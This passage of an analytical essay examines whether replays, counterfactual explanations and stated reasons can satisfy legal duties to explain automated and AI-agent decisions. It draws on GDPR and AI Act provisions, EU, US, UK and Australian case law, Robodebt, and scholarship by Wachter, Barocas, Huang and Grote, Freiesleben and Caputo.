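The arrangement is like the sealed envelope Kroll and colleagues proposed, with an official who may open it. It protects the company's secrets, but CK has to trust that the official understood the contents.

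### Whether a replay would satisfy the court

If the bank answered the applicant's Article 15 request with its ten matching refusals, they would not be an explanation in the court's sense, because they identify neither the data the agent used nor any principle it applied to that data.

A frozen replay contains much more, and may show every record the agent fetched and every calculation it requested. But if the bank sends her all of it, she gets the exhaustive description of steps that the court found inadequate. A log as long as Nakajima's would fail this standard, however accurate it was.

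The words "actually applied" create a different problem for live reruns because they refer to what happened in the applicant's case. A bank that has since changed the model, the lending policy or the credit file can't find out what it applied by running the current version. An explanation drawn from Han's refitted credit model, for instance, would have described a procedure that wasn't used in the original denial. A bank could make this mistake in good faith if it kept no record of which version it had used.

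Replay is still useful to a bank that has to explain a decision. A stored trace can show which figures the agent received. Rerunning the same version with one figure changed can show how much that figure mattered, which is the kind of information the court thought might suffice for CK. The bank could then tell the applicant that it compared her monthly income of €2,000 with loan repayments of €920, that it refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income, and that it would have approved her at €800. If the €920 includes €200 for a car loan she paid off last year, she would know to dispute that amount.

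Someone has to select and translate these facts, and a person may reasonably doubt the selection. An authority or a judge can then also use the complete trace as evidence to check whether the short explanation matches the run.

Even a good explanation under Article 15 leaves out things she may want to know. "Procedure and principles" covers the 40% limit, but not obviously the reasons for choosing 40%, or whether the limit is fair to people with low incomes. The judgment entitles her to know how the bank reached its decision, but she has to argue about whether it was justified when she contests it.

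### The law as of December 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for violating the prohibition in Article 22. CNIL, the French regulator, reported the fine in *Automated decisions* in August 2026. Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, and that they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver cannot earn money through the platform.

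The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, contrary to Article 13, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators (*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, so the fine isn't final. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company disputed that it had ever automated permanent deactivations and said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

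The case supports some of Edwards and Veale's pessimism about individual rights. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers, who acted through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, rather than individually. The association complained in 2020 about a practice that went back to 2018. Uber was fined in 2026, but the fine does not give any driver an explanation of why the software blocked him.

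Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement of when organisations may make such decisions. It would have kept the three exceptions, but allowed an organisation to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present a bank with loan officers may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

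Member state governments have resisted part of this in the Council of the EU. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restores a prohibition with exceptions but keeps the more generous reading of the contract exception. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The draft also preserves the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision.

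A change elsewhere in the package could matter more to people seeking an explanation. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, they can get one through an access request under Article 15. The Commission proposed letting a controller refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing her rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might have tried that argument against an applicant who wanted the information for a lawsuit. The Council's May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, and confirms that people may use access requests to exercise their other rights. But it also counts a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abusive, and a bank facing a claim might read those words broadly.

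None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 continues to apply. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, Parliament still had no position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

Unlike Article 22, the EU AI Act explicitly names a right to explanation. Article 86, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely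 automated, so the right also covers decisions that a loan officer makes herself after consulting an agent. Since Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, its main use after *Dun & Bradstreet* is for these partly automated decisions.

Whether applicants can rely on Article 86 yet is not entirely clear. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since August. But the high-risk rules were postponed to December 2027, and a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until the rules on classifying systems apply. The better reading is probably that the right already applies, because Annex III already lists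 the systems concerned and the legislators left Article 86 unchanged when they postponed the high-risk rules.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. They allow organisations to automate most significant decisions without relying on an exception, and keep tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

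The British list of safeguards, like the European one, does not mention an explanation. To get one, an applicant in Britain would have to rely on the right of access, as CK did, which still covers meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet*, but they don't have to follow it.

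## The case for counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR gives nobody a right to have a particular decision explained, but they thought people should get an explanation anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which they wrote with Chris Russell, proposes telling people what would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell a refused applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She wouldn't have to follow a calculation with millions of internal variables, and the bank could keep the workings of its model a trade secret. The CJEU later suggested that information of this kind might be enough for CK, the Austrian phone customer.

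Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and change their situation to get a better result. The applicant learns from the £45,000 figure that her income mattered. If she already earns £47,000, she knows which of the bank's records to check first and can contest the refusal. If she does earn £30,000, she can tell whether her next pay rise will make it worth applying again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would offer explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where a human took part, and so avoid the limits of Article 22.

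### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered version of the applicant's file that gets the desired result and differs as little as possible from the real one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell write the search as

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's file, written as a list of numbers such as her income and years in her job, and x′ is the altered file. The trained model f, which stays fixed, turns a file into a score, and y′ is the score she needed. The squared term is zero when the altered file gets exactly that score. The function d measures the distance between the two files, and "arg min" means the x′ that makes the whole expression smallest. λ sets the penalty for missing the target score. The computer raises λ step by step, searching again each time, until the altered file scores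 close enough to y′.

Since a year of employment and a pound of income are not comparable amounts, d needs a common scale. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The formula divides the change in each feature k by MADₖ and adds up the results. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the middle value. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Minimizing the sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

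The way variables are scaled can determine the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then searched for changes that would have given one black student, with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, an average prediction. A search without a common scale raised the grade average to an implausible 5.3. The formula above left the grades alone and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both searches also changed the student's race to white.

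That change is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The same network scored the white students, but their counterfactuals did not mention race. So if a lender's explanation leaves out race, the applicant can't infer that race played no part.

### Several true answers to one refusal

Suppose a bank adds an applicant's annual income, in thousands of euros, to four points for each year in her current job, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. A woman who earns €30,000 and has held her job for two years scores 30 + 8 = 38, so the bank refuses her. Both of these statements are true:

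- She would have got the loan with an income of €42,000, because 42 + 8 = 50.
- She would have got the loan after five years in her job, because 30 + 20 = 50.

Combinations work too, such as €4,000 more income and two more years.

Suppose the median absolute deviation among the bank's customers is €8,000 for income and 1.5 years for employment. The change in income then has a distance of €12,000 / €8,000 = 1.5, and the change in employment has a distance of 3 / 1.5 = 2, so the search returns the change in income. If the customers' incomes varied less, with a deviation of €4,000, the change in income would have a distance of 3 and the search would return the change in employment. The woman would get a different explanation even though neither her file nor the lending rule had changed.

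Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that one decision can have many true counterfactuals and recommend giving people a varied set instead of only the nearest one.

### A rerun with one fact changed

The bank can check either statement by rerunning its model with one input changed. As with Han's test of the older credit model, this works only if the bank uses the version that made the decision. Suppose the bank has since cut the reward for each year of employment from four points to three. The new model would show that the woman needed €44,000, which was not true under the version that decided her case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore want organisations to compute counterfactuals when they make a decision, or to keep a copy of the model or a log of its state.

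If the woman reapplies, the bank will assess her with the model it uses then, which may differ from the one it used to refuse her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest that a bank could promise by contract to lend to her if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

The smallest change that would have altered a decision is harder to find when an agent made the decision. The formula assumes a model that scores a fixed list of numbers, while an agent reads documents and may send its tools new queries once a figure changes. If the agent's decisions vary between runs, a single changed result could be due to chance, so an investigator has to run the agent several times on both the original and the altered file. The altered file must also make sense. If the investigator raises the income on the application form but not on the payslip, the agent may refuse because the two disagree. Wachter,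 Mittelstadt and Russell similarly warn that the nearest altered version of an image may not be a realistic image. An investigator can still show that a particular change would have altered an agent's decision, but it is much harder to show that no smaller change would have done so.

### The reasons American lenders must give

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The rule, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the reasons to include the principal ones. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the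 qualifying score is not enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons, based on factors it considered. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. To choose the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or among all applicants.

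This method can give a different answer from a counterfactual. Suppose people who just pass the bank's test average €32,000 in income and four and a half years in their jobs, which gives them 32 + 18 = 50 points. The woman is 2 points behind them on income and 10 points behind on employment, so her principal reason is length of employment. But with the first set of distances, her nearest counterfactual was a higher income.

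Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace this difference to two purposes. Principal reasons are meant to show an applicant what counted most against her, which is closer to a justification, while a counterfactual is meant to show her how to get a different result. If the counterfactual is based on something she can easily change, she might not learn that the decision depended mostly on something she can't.

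The American duty applies whatever technology the lender uses. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, a lender can't excuse itself on the grounds that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. But it did not question their content in the withdrawal notice, as the National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation*, and it left the regulation in place. A lender that uses an agent must still find out and disclose the actual reasons for a refusal.

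### What people can change, and who chooses

Barocas and colleagues object that changing a value in a file is not the same as an action a person can take. Suppose the woman reads that she needed a salary of €42,000 and finds a new job that pays it. Her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 42, and the bank refuses her again. If she had stayed two more years and got a raise to €34,000, she would have reached 50. The explanation was true, but it did not mention employment, so she had no reason to think changing jobs would hurt her.

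Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately left such connections out. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that the connections matter less when someone is looking for errors in her file. If a clerk mistypes her salary, for example, her start date doesn't change. The objection is therefore stronger against counterfactuals used as advice about the future than against those used to find mistakes.

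Barocas and colleagues also question the common scale. Statistics about other customers don't measure how hard a change would be for this woman, who may be caring for a parent or need the loan next month. She may also have other reasons to change jobs, such as better health insurance. To give her suitable advice, the bank would have to learn about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because a lender has to intrude on people's lives to help them run their lives themselves.

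Even good advice can fail if a change that first raises an applicant's score later lowers it. A model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job higher than those who have stayed longer, so an applicant who waits too long could hurt her chances. The decision may also have more than two possible outcomes. A bank could tell her how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate without telling her how to get a lower rate.

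The bank in the last example has a conflict of interest, since it chooses which true statement to send and can choose the one that earns it the most. Giving her more counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would reduce that power but also reveal more of the model. Anyone who knew that the rule was a simple sum could work out from the two counterfactuals in the example that one year of employment was worth €4,000 of income. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt these methods if they can't protect their models.

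### Grounds for demanding a review

Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals help people contest decisions. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, but find that counterfactuals often fail to meet even this lower standard.

The first case is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and a lawsuit challenged personality tests that led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions. A useful counterfactual for him would be that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still need to show that his illness lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work, and reports from his previous jobs could help with the second point. A counterfactual saying that he would have got the job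 with a PhD might be equally true, but it would give him nothing to contest.

When several different changes would each have altered the result, an employer that wants to avoid a challenge can cite a harmless one, a practice known as explanation hacking. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change would also have altered the result. But somebody has to find that counterfactual, and it may involve changing several features at once. For example, an applicant might still be rejected if only their race or only their sex were changed, but get an interview if both were. With ten features that each have two values, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

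A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, so it is reasonable for the model to link the two. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be lower" could help him argue that the model is wrong about him, if he knows enough medicine to see why.

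Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. She would discover the error if the bank told her that she needed a ratio below a certain figure and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might send a counterfactual about something else. The woman in the lending example has the same problem if she has worked in her job for six years but the bank has recorded two. She would discover the mistake from the statement about five years of employment but not from the one about income. The bank could find the error more easily and reliably by showing her the file and asking whether it is correct.

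Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own counterfactuals to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. The number of queries has to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information. A case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model would help people choose their questions. Huang and Grote compare this to a doctor asking a patient about a headache, because the patient knows her own life best but may not know which part of it is relevant.

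This is an improvement because the bank no longer chooses the explanation. But it loses much of the appeal of counterfactuals, since case workers cost money and a bank would have to keep old models available for questions. Huang and Grote acknowledge that understanding a model also helps people game it, especially already privileged people, and they leave open how much of a downside is tolerable. A case worker employed by the bank might also steer people away from the most damaging questions, so the case worker's independence matters as well as their expertise.

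### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should make the bank reverse its decision about a loan applicant. They judge the decision by the bank's own cut-off for the probability of repayment. They prove that a counterfactual can reveal an error in a case similar to the applicant's without showing that the decision about her was wrong.

Suppose the bank refuses the woman at €41,900 and would approve her at €42,000. If two applicants with such similar incomes deserve the same decision, the bank must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake might be approving the one with the higher income. Sometimes similar people deserve different decisions. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the adult can legally take on the loan.

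The proof does not rule out Behm's kind of challenge, because Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside and consider only whether the bank judged the applicant correctly by its own standard. A counterfactual showing that she would have got the loan if she had been white can still be a reason to reverse the refusal, because the objection is to the use of race.

On their narrower question, Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so the bank could have ended up with a different model that was just as good. Suppose it trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 refuse the woman while 30 approve her. If she deserves the loan, 70 of the models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has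 at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, assuming her file is correct. The bank can't discover this by rerunning only the model it chose.

An error in the file is another ground for reversal. If the woman proves that she has worked in her job for six years, and the model approves her once the bank corrects the record, the bank can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the data the bank used and test how the model responds to the corrected values.

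The third is evidence left out of the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers an accusation of cheating with dated drafts and handwritten notes. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. If the model has no input for such a fact, neither a rerun nor a counterfactual can show how it would affect the result.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra evidence with a theorem that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they have more information. If every error counts equally, this is guaranteed only when the cut-off is 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each appear to have a 92% chance. The bank lends to all of them, and roughly eight of those decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half have a 99% chance and half an 85%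 chance. The bank now refuses the second half, and more than 40 of those refusals are wrong because the applicant would have repaid. The evidence helps a bank for which a default is much worse than a lost customer, but it increases the number of people the bank wrongly refuses.

An individual applicant can still have a strong case for having the bank consider her new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports this, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. But the bank usually has no model that includes her job contract, so somebody has to judge how much the contract improves her chances of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues expect that judgement to come from a negotiation in which the applicant has to explain why the new fact should change the result.

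## The case for stated reasons: what administrative law demands

Freiesleben and colleagues expect an applicant refused by a bank to explain why it should reverse its decision. Administrative law, which governs public authorities, puts the burden of explaining on the decision-maker. In its strictest form, the law requires an authority to settle its grounds when it decides, and a court to judge the decision on those grounds alone. Suppose a government agency uses an AI agent to assess claims for disability benefit, and the agent refuses a woman who says she can no longer walk far. When she sues, the agency's lawyers rerun her claim, get the same refusal, and offer the matching runs as the explanation.

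Public bodies carry a heavier burden because a legislature gave them their power for particular purposes. A bank may turn down business for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but a benefits agency may refuse a claim only on grounds the statute allows. The woman also can't take her claim to a competitor. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting duty for automated decisions. The authority must give the legal basis and show how the facts bear on it, so that the citizen can understand the decision and contest it. The duty also makes the authority answerable for the grounds it gives.

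### Grounds fixed when the agency acts

The American rule on timing comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no dishonesty but still made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received shares in the new company. It said it was applying a rule courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

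The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The court accepted that this experience might have supported a new rule, but the Commission hadn't relied on it when it acted. Its order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

Courts are more lenient with other institutions. The Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, as Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, and an appeals court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. The *Chenery* court explained that an appeals court can supply a missing legal argument itself, but that Congress had given the policy judgment to the Commission, so judges who made that judgment would be doing the Commission's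 job.

After the managers won, the Commission reconsidered the case and again ruled against them, this time with a new rationale. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. So the duty entitles people to a decision on grounds the agency has openly adopted, but the new decision may be no better for them.

The benefits agency would lose under *Chenery* if matching runs were all it had. They show that the system tends to refuse the claimant, but a judge needs a stated reason to compare with the statute. A rerun that came with a new rationale would not help. If the refusal letter cited her savings and the rerun cites her medical report, the agency's lawyers would be defending the refusal on a ground the agency didn't give when it made the decision, as the Commission's lawyers were in the 1943 case.

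### The record before the decision-maker

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a six-lane highway through a public park in Memphis. Congress had prohibited federal funding for roads through parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved the route without explaining why there was no such alternative, and when conservation groups sued, his department produced affidavits written for the lawsuit. The court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a review based on the full record the Secretary had when he decided. If the record didn't reveal his reasons, the trial judge could have the officials testify, although courts usually avoid probing the minds of decision-makers. The Secretary could also write new findings, but the judge would have to treat them critically because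 they were written after the decision.

A trace recorded during the original run belongs in such a record, because it shows what the agent looked up about the woman and what it received. A frozen replay makes the same material easier to follow. A live rerun is more like the affidavits, since the agency produces it for the lawsuit.

AI agents offer no good equivalent to human testimony. An official who relied on an agent can testify about her own part in the decision. But the model keeps no memory between calls, so if a lawyer asks it why it refused the claim, its answer will be a new account generated from the transcript. That account might be right, but it is an interpretation of the transcript, much as an outsider's would be.

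### Relevant factors and adequate reasons

*Chenery* and *Overton Park* establish when the grounds for a decision must exist. In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed how good those grounds must be. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) calls the case a demanding version of a duty that courts have applied for over a century. The American road safety regulator had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It dropped the whole requirement after concluding that too many people would detach the belts. It still considered airbags effective but had not discussed requiring airbags alone.

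The court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. A decision normally fails if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or
- gave one too implausible to pass as expertise or a difference of opinion.

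The regulator's defenders told the court that airbags would be hard to install in small cars, among other objections. The court refused to consider these objections because the regulator had never raised them itself.

A replay can be useful under *State Farm*, though often to the claimant rather than the agency. If the trace shows that the agent never opened the report from the woman's specialist, she has good evidence that the agency ignored an important aspect of her claim. If the agent did open it, the trace alone won't show whether the report affected the result.

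The agency's best argument is that the court also said it would uphold an unclear decision if the agency's path "may reasonably be discerned". The agency might say that a readable trace shows that path. This would work if the trace contained a ground that someone with authority had adopted, such as a finding that she can walk 200 metres and that the regulations therefore exclude her. A list of lookups followed by a refusal would leave the judge to guess the ground, which *Chenery* forbids.

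### No new reasons afterwards

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the timing rule to the department's decision to end DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 unauthorised immigrants who had arrived as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. The department announced the decision in 2017. In 2018, after a lower court found the department's explanation inadequate, a new Secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memorandum with further reasons.

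By five votes to four, the court held that the department had acted arbitrarily. It refused to consider Nielsen's new reasons because she had defended the 2017 decision instead of making a new decision. As Brandes recounts, the court allowed agencies to elaborate on their original reasons later but not to add others. It argued that this keeps agencies accountable and spares litigants and judges from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

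Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented on this point. According to Oyez's case summary, he thought Nielsen's memorandum reasonably explained the decision and that the court should have judged it on that basis. His objection has some force, since the department could have issued a new decision the next day on the same grounds. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defends the majority, whose reasoning closely followed a brief he had co-written for some of the challengers. The majority seems right for a decision of this size, because a new decision has its own date and author, and the people affected can respond to it before it takes effect.

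The distinction in *Regents* fits the two kinds of replay fairly well. Suppose the woman's letter said her medical evidence was insufficient. The agency may use the stored trace to add that the agent had found no report less than a year old, because this elaborates on the original reason. It may also run her claim again and issue the result as a new decision, with new reasons and a new right to challenge it. But it can't use the new run to supply different grounds for the old refusal.

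### Reasons in European and English law

In the EU, Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of the right to good administration. As Brandes summarises the case law, the Court of Justice requires institutions to explain their reasoning clearly and unequivocally. It treats a missing explanation as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. The Court held in *Michel v Parliament* (1981) that a person should in principle receive the reasons together with the decision, and that learning them later in court does not cure the omission.

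English law has no general duty to give reasons. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered how the Home Secretary set the minimum time that prisoners serving life sentences for murder would spend in prison as punishment. The Lords held that he had to tell a prisoner what period the judges had recommended and why he had departed from it. Lord Mustill's main ground was fairness, but he added that a prisoner who doesn't know the reasons can't tell whether the decision contains an error a court could correct. Mendoza and Bygrave make much the same argument about the right to contest in the GDPR.

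*South Bucks v Porter* (2004) deals with how detailed an authority's reasons must be. A planning inspector had allowed Linda Porter, a Romany woman in poor health, to keep her mobile home on protected land, and the council argued that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords upheld the reasons. It said that reasons can be brief, but the reader must be able to understand why the authority decided as it did and how it resolved the main disputed issues. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused them substantial prejudice. Matching reruns would not meet this standard, because they don't show how any issue was resolved. A long log could also fail if the reader can't find in it how the agency dealt with the only disputed issue, how far the claimant can walk.

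The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, whose work on English law Brandes summarises, separates explanations of how a decision was made from reasons why it was made, much as Diakopoulos separates explanation from justification. To explain how, the agency could say that the agent read the claim form, recorded a walking distance of 200 metres, and compared it with a limit of 50. To explain why, it would have to say that the regulations set the limit at 50 metres and that the agency counts distance walked in pain. The woman may accept every step of the agent's process and still have a strong case against the reasons, because the legislature may not have meant to count 200 metres walked in agony. A replay can establish how the decision was made, but the reasons contain an interpretation of the law, which the agency has to adopt and defend.

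Cobbe also warns that public bodies may offer justifications they construct after the decision. She suggests that the law may need a way for the official named as decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt the system's output.

### A letter that was not a decision

All these duties presuppose that somebody has made a decision. An Australian appeals court questioned whether anybody had in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter that the official did not see before it went out. The letter said the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

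Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process that leads to a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that Pintarich could stop paying interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt to automation, and that a person who receives such a letter should be able to treat it as what it appears to be.

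The majority's test is poorly suited to AI agents. If an agent refuses a claim and no official considers it, the agency might argue that it has made no decision, and therefore owes no reasons and leaves the court nothing to review. It could use the same argument to withdraw an approval that it later regretted. A replay would not help the claimant. Even if Pintarich had shown that the software would produce the same letter every time, he would still have lost, because nobody disputed where the letter came from.

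Legislatures can close the gap, as Australia's has in some areas. Its social security legislation treats a decision made by a computer program under official arrangements as the responsible official's own. Where there is no such provision, Kerr's approach is better, because an authority that chooses to act through software should have to answer for what the software does.

### Robodebt: a consistent rule without a legal basis

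From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used automated calculations to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was far simpler than any AI agent. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

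Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software averaged her wages over the year's 26 fortnights, which assigned A$500 of income to each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. It then calculated a supposed overpayment, and she had to prove it wrong, which could require payslips from years before.

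Rerunning the calculation would have given the same debt each time, and everyone with the same figures would have received the same demand. The fault was that an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which was what mattered in law. In a test case in November 2019, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish the debt. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said when he approved a settlement in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

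Bolinder (2026), discussing American law, argues that courts should decide whether an agency had legal authority before they ask whether it reasoned well. Robodebt illustrates why the order matters. A letter that clearly explained the averaging would have satisfied someone who checked only for clarity, but the debt would still have been unlawful.

Clear reasons would still have helped. If the government had written "we have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" in its demand, the student would have known exactly what to dispute, and a lawyer might have noticed that the assumption had no basis in the statute. The Royal Commission recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear route to review, and open its business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Because the government had applied averaging consistently, it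 could identify the affected debts once it accepted that the method was unlawful, and refund people who had never complained. Kroll and colleagues predicted this advantage for sealed rules.

### A new record for government AI

American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of which they classed as high-impact. Caputo (2026) cites these figures in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* and proposes how courts should review the resulting decisions. The title refers to three earlier compromises between expert government and public control, which followed the railways, the Great Depression and the rise of complex environmental science. Each time, judges who couldn't assess an agency's expertise checked its procedures and records.

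Caputo (2025) suggested in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that AI systems used in governance should give reasons, as agencies must. Caputo is more sceptical in the 2026 article, arguing that if courts ask only for an explanation of an AI-assisted decision, they invite after-the-fact rationalisation and learn only that the agency can give a plausible account of the output.

Caputo would therefore add a "Model and System Dossier" to the ordinary administrative record. The agency would use it to describe what the system decides, what data it learned from, how often it errs for different groups of people, and how often human reviewers overrule it. The dossier would also include the results of attempts to make the system fail, the plan for monitoring it, the officials responsible, and anything the supplier keeps secret. A log would list every change to the system. The agency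 would have to document what it can reconstruct about individual decisions and the known limits of those reconstructions.

Caputo would require more when retraining significantly changes who gets a benefit or which factors decide it. The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. In one of his examples, a model that used to rely on applicants' work history relies on medical evidence after retraining. The approval rate might stay the same, but applicants would need to send different documents. If a change amounts to a new rule, the agency should follow the procedure for amending rules.

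Courts would then practise what Caputo calls deference to audit. If the agency has kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors verify the work, judges would presume the technical side of its decisions is reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed. The court could then send the matter back to the agency without cancelling every decision the system has made, because cancellation might leave millions of people waiting. Caputo would reserve cancellation for serious failures, such as systematically denying benefits to eligible people.

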